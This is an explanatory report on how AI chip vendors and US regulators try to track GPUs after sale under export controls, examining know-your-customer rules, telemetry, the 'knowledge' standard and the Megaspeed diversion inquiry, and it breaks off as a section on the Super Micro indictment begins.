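# Can AI chip vendors verify where their GPUs are operating? Customer checks, telemetry, location checks and their limits

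## What a chip vendor knows once a chip is sold

AI chips are processors that carry out a very large number of calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and in practice the two terms are now used almost interchangeably. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia created the GPU in 1999 for computer games and did not hear until the early 2010s that Stanford researchers were using it for other purposes. Chip vendors are the companies that design and sell these processors, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD.

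Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on licences and investigates breaches. BIS justifies the rules on military grounds, arguing in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that China uses such chips to speed up military planning and to improve its design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

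The rules have changed often. BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries and using data centres abroad. In May 2025 the government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the rules then returned to what they were in December 2024, allowing sales to many destinations but strictly limiting those to China and some other countries. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. In November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled to China at Senate hearing*, Washington added licence requirements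 for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The presence of an Nvidia chip in China therefore proves little by itself, since the chip may have arrived before the controls or under a licence. The rules forbid diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Smuggling is deliberate diversion. Recognising diversion requires knowing both where a chip is and the terms on which it was exported.

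BIS cannot easily find this out alone. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the bureau relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures of their own violations and checks on buyers abroad. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even this would not be enough, and conclude that private companies will have to do much of the checking. Chip vendors are obvious candidates because they made the chips and keep some contact with them through software and repairs.

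### The sales chain

A chip can reach its final owner by several routes. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished computers from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which combine the vendor's chips with memory, storage and networking parts. The third route is through distributors, only a few of which are large (Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are numerous small firms all over the world.

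The number of sales between the vendor and the data centre matters more than the number of routes. A cloud company that buys from Nvidia is one sale away from the vendor. If a chip goes from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and finally a data centre, it has been sold four times, and Nvidia took part only in the first sale. Factories outside the United States also make most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad. Feldgoise points out that this gives US law enforcement less chance to detect a diversion or step in.

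On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and placed the leak with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Taken literally, that means the reseller in the longest chain above. Huang said Nvidia binds its direct customers to the export rules but has very little visibility once they sell the systems on, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

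So the vendor loses track of the chip at the first resale. When Nvidia sells a chip directly, it knows the owner and the delivery address, but if the owner is a cloud company, the chip's users are renters who have no contract with Nvidia.

A vendor can still learn something about its chips after selling them. Nvidia employees visit customers' data centres, and in 2025 a visit to a Malaysian site used by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, led Nvidia to stop supplying the company. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave House members detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government, according to the Republican Brian Mast, whose remarks appear in Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). A vendor can evidently learn a good deal about buyers that interest it, but it is much worse placed to learn about buyers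 it has never heard of.

### Where, who and for what

The question of where a chip went covers its end location (where it runs), its end user (whoever controls or rents it) and its end use (what it computes). Export rules apply to all three. A licence may depend on the destination, on whether the buyer is on the Entity List (BIS's register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements), or on whether the work serves weapons or military intelligence.

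Knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it or for what. For example, a chip may sit in the Malaysian data centre for which its owner bought it while an engineer in Beijing rents it over the internet. A perfect tracking device would confirm only that the chip is where its owner declared. Whether the user is acceptable depends on the rules about remote access. If the engineer is training a model, the vendor cannot tell from the rack or the contract whether the model will answer customer emails or help plan air defence.

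Inferring a fact is also different from verifying it. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that shows, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. Most of a vendor's information doesn't meet that standard. A delivery address or a customer's signed statement supports an inference about where a chip runs, but a smuggler would sign the same statement as an honest customer. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues set a stricter test for methods of locating chips, which must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the methods they reviewed, they found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, currently pass.

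Different evidence becomes available as a chip moves from order to repair.

| Stage | What the vendor may see | Question it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer's identity, owners, line of business, quantity, declared purpose | End user, end use | The buyer supplies most of the facts; shell companies hide owners |
| Shipping | Waybills, carrier tracking, warehouse receipts, serial numbers | End location, up to delivery | Covers the vendor's own sale only; people forge documents |
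| Installation | Site visit, video tour, the data centre's declaration of power and space | End location, end user | One moment in time; the owner can stage it or move the chips later |
| Operation | Telemetry (the device's reports on its own state), internet address, timed replies | End location, some hints of use | Needs a chip that is switched on and connected, and often a willing owner |
| Repair | Serial number, sender's address, requests for software support | End location, end user | Covers only chips whose holders ask for help |

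Any method that depends on the chip's replies provides no information between the factory and the chip's first connection to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald note. It therefore can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage as it happens.

Inference can still be useful despite these limits. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. The legal threshold is also well below verification.

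### Who answers for a chip after resale

Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under the current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for chips that distributors or resellers resell, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. The resellers, including foreign ones, remain liable. BIS can impose civil penalties on them on its own, and the Justice Department can indict individuals and seek their extradition. Tracing the chips through a foreign company's records is harder, and may be impractical without an agreement with that company's government.

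The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define knowledge broadly. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and what BIS calls "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful effort to avoid learning the facts. The standard has been part of the export rules since 1996, according to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, which compares it with the similar test in American anti-bribery law.

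BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance, explains how a company should behave under this standard. The procedure starts with red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest a wrong destination, user or use. BIS's examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer declining routine installation, and a freight forwarder appearing as the final destination. Without a red flag, the seller may rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate further. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise the seller should either refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge".

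Two of the later red flags fit the chip trade closely. BIS treats an order as suspect when the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, particularly for advanced computing items, where a seller would typically know. It also sees a red flag when a customer asks someone to service, install or upgrade an item whose licence history is uncertain. A vendor's exposure can therefore arise years after the sale, when a customer asks it to repair a server.

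BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", meaning they must not cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, for example by having sales staff steer customers away from discussing final destinations. Avoiding bad news in this way does not protect a company from liability and would usually count as an aggravating factor. Because the law can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, BIS expects companies to pass such knowledge to responsible senior officials. Failing to set up a way to do this can itself be a form of self-blinding.

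This is why the argument in Congress in December 2026 focused so much on who knew what. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Huang's prepared statement, which said that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. The legal test is broader than belief, because a company can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing that it is happening or will happen. After the interview with Teter, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. That is an opponent's summary of a closed session, and Huang's written testimony described a team that works to keep bad actors from obtaining the technology. If Meeks is right, however, this is the kind of gap that BIS warns about.

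The government can also remove doubt about what a vendor knows by sending an "is informed" letter, in which BIS formally notifies the company that it needs a licence to ship to a named customer. Nvidia has stressed that it never received one about Megaspeed. This supports its case, but a company can acquire knowledge in other ways.

### What BIS asks of chip sellers

The general guidance predates the AI boom by decades. On 13 May 2025, BIS added guidance specific to AI chips, which lists eleven more red flags and seven due diligence steps.

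Several of the new red flags concern the buyer. It may have received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or its imports may have jumped since then. Its address may be a private home, a virtual office or a law firm, or the English and non-English versions of its website may differ in suspicious ways. Other flags concern the data centre, which should be able to confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers it is about to receive. A cloud company also raises a flag if it cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is based.

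The recommended steps for sellers include checking a new customer's date of incorporation and ownership, obtaining a signed end-use certificate, and requesting a written declaration from the data centre. Sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny because they could supply large amounts of computing to Chinese developers.

These signals vary a lot in value. Power and cooling are hard to fake on a site visit, and a buyer with 5,000 GPUs and nowhere to run them is suspicious. The history test is much weaker because honest cloud companies founded to serve the AI boom also bought their first advanced chips after October 2022. It will flag them constantly, and a busy compliance office will learn to ignore it. The larger limitation is that most of the steps produce only documents. BIS describes on-site visits, or independent auditors in their place, as a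 best practice but does not require them. Avellar and Grunewald also observe that customer checks can screen buyers before export but cannot monitor them afterwards.

### Why a vendor may not want more data

A vendor can technically keep monitoring its chips after selling them, at least in part. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025, reports the health, identity and location of data-centre GPUs whose owners opt in. But the knowledge standard gives a vendor a reason to hesitate before monitoring chips it has sold.

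Suppose monitoring software shows a group of GPUs, sold to a Singaporean firm, connecting from an internet address in China. The vendor, which could previously say honestly that it had no sign of trouble, now has a red flag. It must ask questions, and until it has good answers it takes a risk whenever it ships to that customer, replaces a faulty board or helps with an upgrade. If it does nothing, the record remains in its database, available to prosecutors. Internet addresses produce many false alarms, so following up on them across a large installed base becomes a serious burden. But a vendor that declines such data starts to look as if it is deliberately keeping itself ignorant.

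A vendor's legal risk from declining to collect location data depends on how it declines. BIS forbids a company to cut off information that comes to it in the normal course of business, but says sellers have no general duty to investigate when nothing looks wrong. On a plain reading, a vendor that never builds a tracking system is probably within the rules. A vendor that builds one and then strips out the location field, or keeps the logs from its compliance staff, is at much greater legal risk. Many cases fall in a grey area between these two, such as a vendor that could easily switch on a location feature but keeps finding reasons to wait. If red flags raise doubts about a particular customer, the vendor has a duty to inquire, and it becomes hard to justify not using a tool it already has.

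Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, but the guidance concerns individual transactions. General awareness of smuggling does not amount to awareness of a high probability that a given buyer is a smuggler.

Data creates liability only for a company that learns of a problem and carries on. Under the guidance, the company can always refuse the sale or take the facts to BIS. The main risk of collecting data is therefore lost revenue, plus the cost of staff to review it. These are commercial reasons to prefer not to know, which excuse a vendor less than legal ones would.

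### How many chips go astray

How much this matters depends on the scale of diversion, about which the public figures disagree wildly. They also count different things.

The largest estimate, cited by CSET's Tavenner, is that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nobody can observe such totals directly. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers at the research organisations Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have built statistical models from those reports to estimate the rest.

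The models are weakest on the share of smuggling that nobody has detected. If known schemes account for a volume K and a fraction h of all smuggling remains hidden, the total is K / (1 − h), which is twice K if half is hidden and ten times K if 90% is hidden. Feldgoise uses these two shares to show how uncertain the estimates are, and no available data can show which is closer to the truth. A figure such as 450,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

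In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told the news site Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling was "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA. It is unclear from the statement whether the percentage is a share of chips, revenue or computing power, and whether it covers one year or several. One of the court cases, in New York, concerned $2.5 billion of servers. If all of that hardware counted, it would be less than half of one percent only of a total above $500 billion, so Nvidia is either using a total that large or counting only part of the hardware.

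Whatever total it is divided by, Nvidia's figure includes only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and taken to court. It is therefore a minimum, built from much the same evidence that the statistical models start from, and it can be accurate even if the estimate of 450,000 is also roughly right. It cannot show that smuggling is a nonfactor, because it leaves out every scheme that succeeded.

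Culper Research, a short-seller that stands to gain if Nvidia's share price falls, alleged that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Quartz (2026). That percentage is based on where demand originates, so it could include GPUs that never leave a Malaysian data centre but serve a Chinese customer, which a count of smuggled chips would exclude.

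## Megaspeed: vetting a customer and reading its orders

Megaspeed International is a Singapore neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips over the internet. It puts Nvidia GPUs in data centres across South-East Asia, and by 2025 it had become Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. People often confuse two claims about it. The first is that some of its GPUs went to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no court has found it to be true. The second is that Chinese companies rent its GPUs abroad. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the US government tolerated such renting until November 2026.

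### Origin, owners and purchases

Megaspeed registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which draws on business filings. It came out of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was Megaspeed's managing director for eight months in 2023.

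Swiftdata, which now owns all of Megaspeed, registered in Singapore in October 2023. On 10 November a British Virgin Islands entity belonging to Alice Huang sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, according to the condensed press timeline in Head Topics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out computing on Nvidia equipment.

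Megaspeed reported no revenue and $33 million of assets in 2023, then $294 million of revenue and $3 billion of assets in 2024. The growth began with the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which signed a service agreement in January 2024 and made a payment under it in June. Megaspeed's subsidiaries then began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, bringing in about $2 billion worth in the second half of 2024. Sales rose sharply again in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to impose new licence requirements on the region.

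Megaspeed's total purchases are usually put at $4.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, repeats this figure in its September 2026 investigation but credits it to Bloomberg and the New York Times, so its report is not an independent count. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which showed at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. That is about $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server.

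The $4.6 billion is also a figure for imports, and nobody has shown how much of it, if any, went on to China. C4ADS reports far less diversion, and through other channels. It found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together these come to about $15 million. C4ADS argues, reasonably, that its findings understate the problem, because it could count only chips that public documents mention by name. Its concern about Megaspeed is that the company has a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

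### The inquiries and the lost lease

ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and that the Justice Department later took over the case. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* attributes those dates to the Republican senator Mike Rounds, but Head Topics places Commerce's request in June. On 24 June, BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out a voluntary on-site check of Megaspeed.

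A New York Times investigation made the affair public in October 2025. Within days, Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate. His letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025) repeated the newspaper's main findings, including near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes. Singapore's police then said they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its inquiry could clear Megaspeed under Singapore law without settling whether the company broke US export controls.

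Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its data centres seemed able to hold. It also reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath. Megaspeed had circulated an investor presentation that illustrated its largest data centre with a rendering of a Shanghai project linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg later reported, based on filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to her and to Megaspeed had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at the site. Even if that is right, serial numbers or shipping records would be needed to show that the chips came from Megaspeed's own imports.

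Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, then ended its contract with Megaspeed at a Malaysian site that housed some of Megaspeed's hardware. It gave the 68.4 megawatts of power to another cloud provider, Zenplayer. Bridge told its lenders about the change in a February 2026 memo, according to News Quantified's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge ended the contract because of the American investigation, which had not produced a finding.

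Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, still on its website eleven months later, it said there was no evidence of illicit transfers and that this "demonstrates that we are a compliant and legitimate company". The investigations were still open, so a lack of evidence did not establish that. Mint's *What is Megaspeed?* reports that in November 2026 the company also said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it and found no violations. This is Megaspeed's own account of their conclusions.

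The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November 2026, which is an administrative decision, not a conviction. Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia was still investigating but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department was also investigating. It had sent Nvidia subpoenas but did not view Nvidia as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Singapore's inquiry also remained open. The committee gave Huang 30 days to answer follow-up questions and expected to hear Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

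### Know-your-customer checks, applied to Megaspeed

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller collects and verifies facts about a buyer's identity, owners and purpose. Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters already do this, but that most only gather general company information and sometimes compare it with a local business register. The two propose a fuller procedure for high-risk cases. Enough details about Megaspeed are public to work through that procedure and see where a careful reviewer in November 2023 might have stopped.

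The reviewer starts with documents from the buyer, which give its legal name, registration number and address, its parent companies and shareholders, the names of its executives, the intended use, the addresses where the chips will run, and a declaration that the work will not serve military ends or weapons of mass destruction. For Megaspeed, these papers would have shown a company that had changed its name eight months earlier and belonged to a parent registered at most six weeks before the sale. The same two Singapore citizens were to be the only officers on file at both companies. Such a short history is a reason to look harder at whoever is behind the buyer, although none of this is improper and it is ordinary for a holding company to have the same officers as its subsidiary.

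The reviewer then screens every name against the US government's lists: the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. The government added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, so a search for its name there in 2023 would have found nothing. Screening finds companies that the government has already identified, so anyone setting up a buyer for evasion will choose a name that is on no list.

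At least some of Megaspeed's servers came through Aivres Systems, a California company and an arm of the Chinese technology group Inspur. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that Aivres was itself called Inspur, and changed its name after the US government put Inspur-related firms on a blocklist in March 2023. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres reportedly exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed. Nvidia's website still lists Aivres as an "elite" partner. A reviewer who screens only the buyer would miss the connection to a blocklisted group, because it runs through the seller.

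The third task is tracing beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, regardless of whose names are on the register. The reviewer follows the shareholdings upwards until they reach people. Tracing Megaspeed to Swiftdata is easy, but accounts of the ownership beyond that differ. An Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS found owners with possible Chinese ties. Both could be accurate, since a company with no Chinese names on its register can still be funded or controlled from China, and possible ties are a weak finding that could apply to a great many Singaporean businesses.

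It is less clear who controls Megaspeed. Its filings name Tan Yong Pong as a director. Senator Cotton's office described the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, who may be the same man. According to a US government statement about the June 2025 check, agents interviewed "CEO Alice Huang", more than a year and a half after she reportedly left the job. A reviewer who asked in 2025 who ran the company and compared the answer with the register would have had good reason to hesitate. Automated ownership databases can help, but Avellar and Grunewald caution that a database with incomplete or outdated records will miss the people who are best at concealing their role.

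Finally, the reviewer compares the order with the buyer's business, which Avellar and Grunewald call a line-of-business cross-check. The customer declares what it does and what it will run, and the reviewer checks registers, annual reports and accounts to see whether that is believable. Their example of a mismatch is a biology laboratory with unusually high computing use. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up a front company whose declared business would justify the purchase.

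A neocloud is a nearly perfect front for this purpose, since buying GPUs is its whole business. Only the size of Megaspeed's order would have raised questions, because a company with $33 million of assets and no revenue was about to buy $2 billion of hardware. Its 2024 cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going to investment, although its assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. Someone else was evidently financing most of the cost. Supplier credit or advance payments from customers could explain that, and Alibaba's contract makes advance payments quite plausible. But if Alibaba's money paid for the GPUs, the vendor needs to know what Alibaba received in return.

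Nvidia did vet Megaspeed. In October 2025 it said that its field operations, finance and compliance teams rigorously evaluate all partners. Jensen Huang testified that the vetting had covered Megaspeed's engineering ability, commitments from major customers such as Alibaba, and the land, power and buildings available for its data centres. These checks are a sensible way to judge whether a partner will pay its bills and get its servers running, but a poor way to tell whether it is hiding something. Alibaba's commitment, for example, counts in the buyer's favour in a commercial assessment but calls for more questions in an export one.

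Jensen Huang also had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, and he conceded that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or to the government. Staff vetting a customer cannot take an executive's ties to that customer into account if nobody tells them.

All these steps are much less useful after the sale. Repeating them can reveal a new owner or a new listing, but not whether the servers are still in the building. When Megaspeed lost its space at Bridge, any GPUs it had there had to move or change hands, and a customer file from 2023 would not show where they went. Partner labels can also be out of date. In November 2026, Megaspeed's website still advertised the company as an Nvidia cloud partner, about seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

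### Comparing deliveries with power

A vendor can go on checking one thing without the customer's help, namely whether the customer has bought more GPUs than it could possibly be running. Electricity is the most useful yardstick, because a data centre's power supply is expensive, slow to expand and usually known to lenders and landlords. The calculation is a single division:

largest possible fleet = site power ÷ power needed per installed GPU

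The power per installed GPU has to include the GPU's share of the power used by the rest of the server, the network and, if the site figure covers it, the cooling. Megaspeed offers Nvidia's H100 and newer GB200 systems. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so 1.5 kilowatts is a reasonable round assumption for the total per GPU, and a range of 1 to 2 kilowatts covers most of the uncertainty. The Bridge site had 68.4 megawatts, and the customs records show 136,000 GPUs delivered.

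| Assumed power per installed GPU | Largest fleet at 68.4 MW | Power needed for 136,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 68,400 | 136 MW |
| 1.5 kW | 45,600 | 204 MW |
| 2.0 kW | 34,200 | 272 MW |

On the middle assumption, the Bridge site could have run about a third of the GPUs that Megaspeed imported. It could not have run them all whichever assumption is used, because 68.4 megawatts spread over 136,000 GPUs is about half a kilowatt each, which is less than an H100 chip can draw even without the rest of the server.

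By itself this shows only that Megaspeed needed about three sites of that size in total, and it did have others. Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *MegaSpeed*, a short entry in the cloud ratings of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they have been tracking a "massive buildout" by the company across Malaysia. They could not get access to any Megaspeed service to test it. That would be expected if a large customer like Alibaba had taken the capacity, but also if there were little capacity to sell. A proper check would add up every site. Bloomberg did a check of this sort, comparing imports with the data centres it could identify, and found a gap.

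Diversion could explain such a gap, but so could several innocent causes. Servers may be waiting for installation. Huang testified that they often stay in boxes for weeks or months, and the rush to buy before 15 May 2025 gave even an honest company a reason to take delivery well ahead of its building work. Some sites may be missing from the outside count because they are new or belong to a landlord. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could also appear twice in customs records. Megaspeed may also have resold hardware to a permitted buyer elsewhere, though that would raise other questions.

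If the gap consists of boxes awaiting installation, it should shrink as sites come into service, provided that new deliveries stop. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, so an innocent backlog should have fallen month by month since then. A gap that stayed the same size for a year would be much harder to explain. The vendor can check this by comparing its own delivery dates with the power and floor space that the customer reported during vetting.

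The method is still crude. At the Bridge site, uncertainty about power per GPU changes the estimate by more than 34,000 GPUs, so a customer that sent a tenth of its fleet elsewhere would pass. The method works best on greedy or careless buyers, and on those whose purchases have few other explanations. A large cloud company with dozens of sites could hide many diverted GPUs within its normal margins.

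### "All accounted for"

After Bloomberg's report in December 2025, Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and that all the chips were accounted for on site. This was a much stronger assurance than arithmetic could give, and it was the public version of the claim that Nvidia had counted every GPU.

Huang's testimony a year later makes that claim hard to accept as stated. Nvidia staff had visited the Malaysian sites and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. According to The Korea Times, Huang told senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed didn't want it to see every box, and that Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Based on Senator Rounds' dates, that happened in June 2025, about six months before Nvidia's public assurance.

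The two statements are compatible if someone opened the boxes later, or if "accounted for" meant that staff counted sealed boxes and assumed the contents. If someone did open them, Nvidia had a good answer that Huang could have given. A count of sealed boxes would support the claim that Megaspeed had received the goods, which nobody doubts, but would leave open whether the GPUs were still inside. To check that, inspectors have to open boxes and test hardware, and the Super Micro prosecutions show why even that can fail.

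It is also unclear whether Nvidia or Megaspeed ended the trade. Huang said Nvidia cut off a customer that had become evasive. According to Cotton's letter, which follows the New York Times, Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling. Perhaps both happened within a few weeks. It matters which came first, because a vendor that acts on its own suspicions is a better safeguard than one whose suspicious customer stops ordering.

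Huang's own statements are the other difficulty. On 17 May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, although by his own testimony he had known about the American investigation since some time in 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren told him at the hearing that he had said the same to Bloomberg only two months earlier, according to *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026), a report by the Slovak public broadcaster STVR. He replied that he had not lied and believed that Megaspeed had not supplied chips to China. He also testified that he learnt of Teter's decision only later and could not recall when. If that is true, Huang was giving public assurances without knowing what his own lawyer had concluded about Megaspeed. "No evidence" fairly described what the inspectors had found, but it left out that Megaspeed had kept them from looking at part of its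 stock.

### Whose interest the checks serve

Nvidia earns money only when a sale goes ahead. Senator John Kennedy put the company's margin on the chips that Megaspeed bought at 75%. That would be about $3.5 billion on the full $4.6 billion customs value, but the real figure must be lower because that value includes other firms' components. A vendor that wrongly refuses a customer loses the sale at once, while one that wrongly accepts a customer faces consequences only if the diversion comes to light, usually years later.

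Cotton's office put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of one US company's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024. But the company could lose those sales without much harm, especially if other buyers were waiting for the same chips. The size of the regional market gives a vendor a stronger incentive not to question customers. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, though that figure reflects where Nvidia invoices, and many of the chips go elsewhere. Even so, a vendor that questioned every young neocloud with Chinese customers would be questioning much of its market there.

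Nvidia also has reasons to vet its customers carefully. Export violations carry criminal penalties, and Megaspeed has hurt Nvidia in Washington more than its orders can have been worth. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the government put the company on the Entity List. But the timing is a reason not to rely on the vendor alone. There were reasons to doubt Megaspeed's age, owners and finances from late 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia refused to sell the month after the Commerce Department asked for its records.

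It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as the person in charge, but Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to a written statement from Huang reported in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). These changes make someone responsible for refusing customers, but Nvidia still benefits from accepting them.

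Nvidia can stop a sale to which it is not a party if the server builder names the final customer. It has said that it neither sells to companies on its block list nor approves server builders' shipments to them. In November 2026, server builders including Dell and Supermicro told clients in four South-East Asian countries that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to ship, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Engadget. This power weakens Huang's defence that the leak lies too far down the supply chain to see, at least for a customer like Megaspeed, which Nvidia had certified, visited and supplied with parts under warranty.

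In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can hold such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Avellar and Grunewald's nearest equivalent is a KYC compliance audit, in which accredited outsiders would examine whether an exporter had really checked its customers. BIS would compare the exporter's reports with licences and shipment records to find large buyers with no report. BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors yet. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays would also have a reason to be lenient, as accountants do, so matching reports against government shipment data is the more valuable half of the idea. Matching would have made Megaspeed hard to overlook by the second half of 2024, when its imports passed $2 billion, but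 it would not have involved physically inspecting the hardware.

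## The Super Micro case: shipping records, serial numbers and inspections

When a customer's file proves little, the obvious remedy is to inspect the hardware. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's staff never saw inside some of the boxes. In the Super Micro case, inspectors entered the buyer's warehouses, but American prosecutors say the people behind the scheme had prepared for the inspections.

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a server maker based in California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment charges all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United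 States and to defraud the government. Super Micro is not a defendant.

### The alleged scheme

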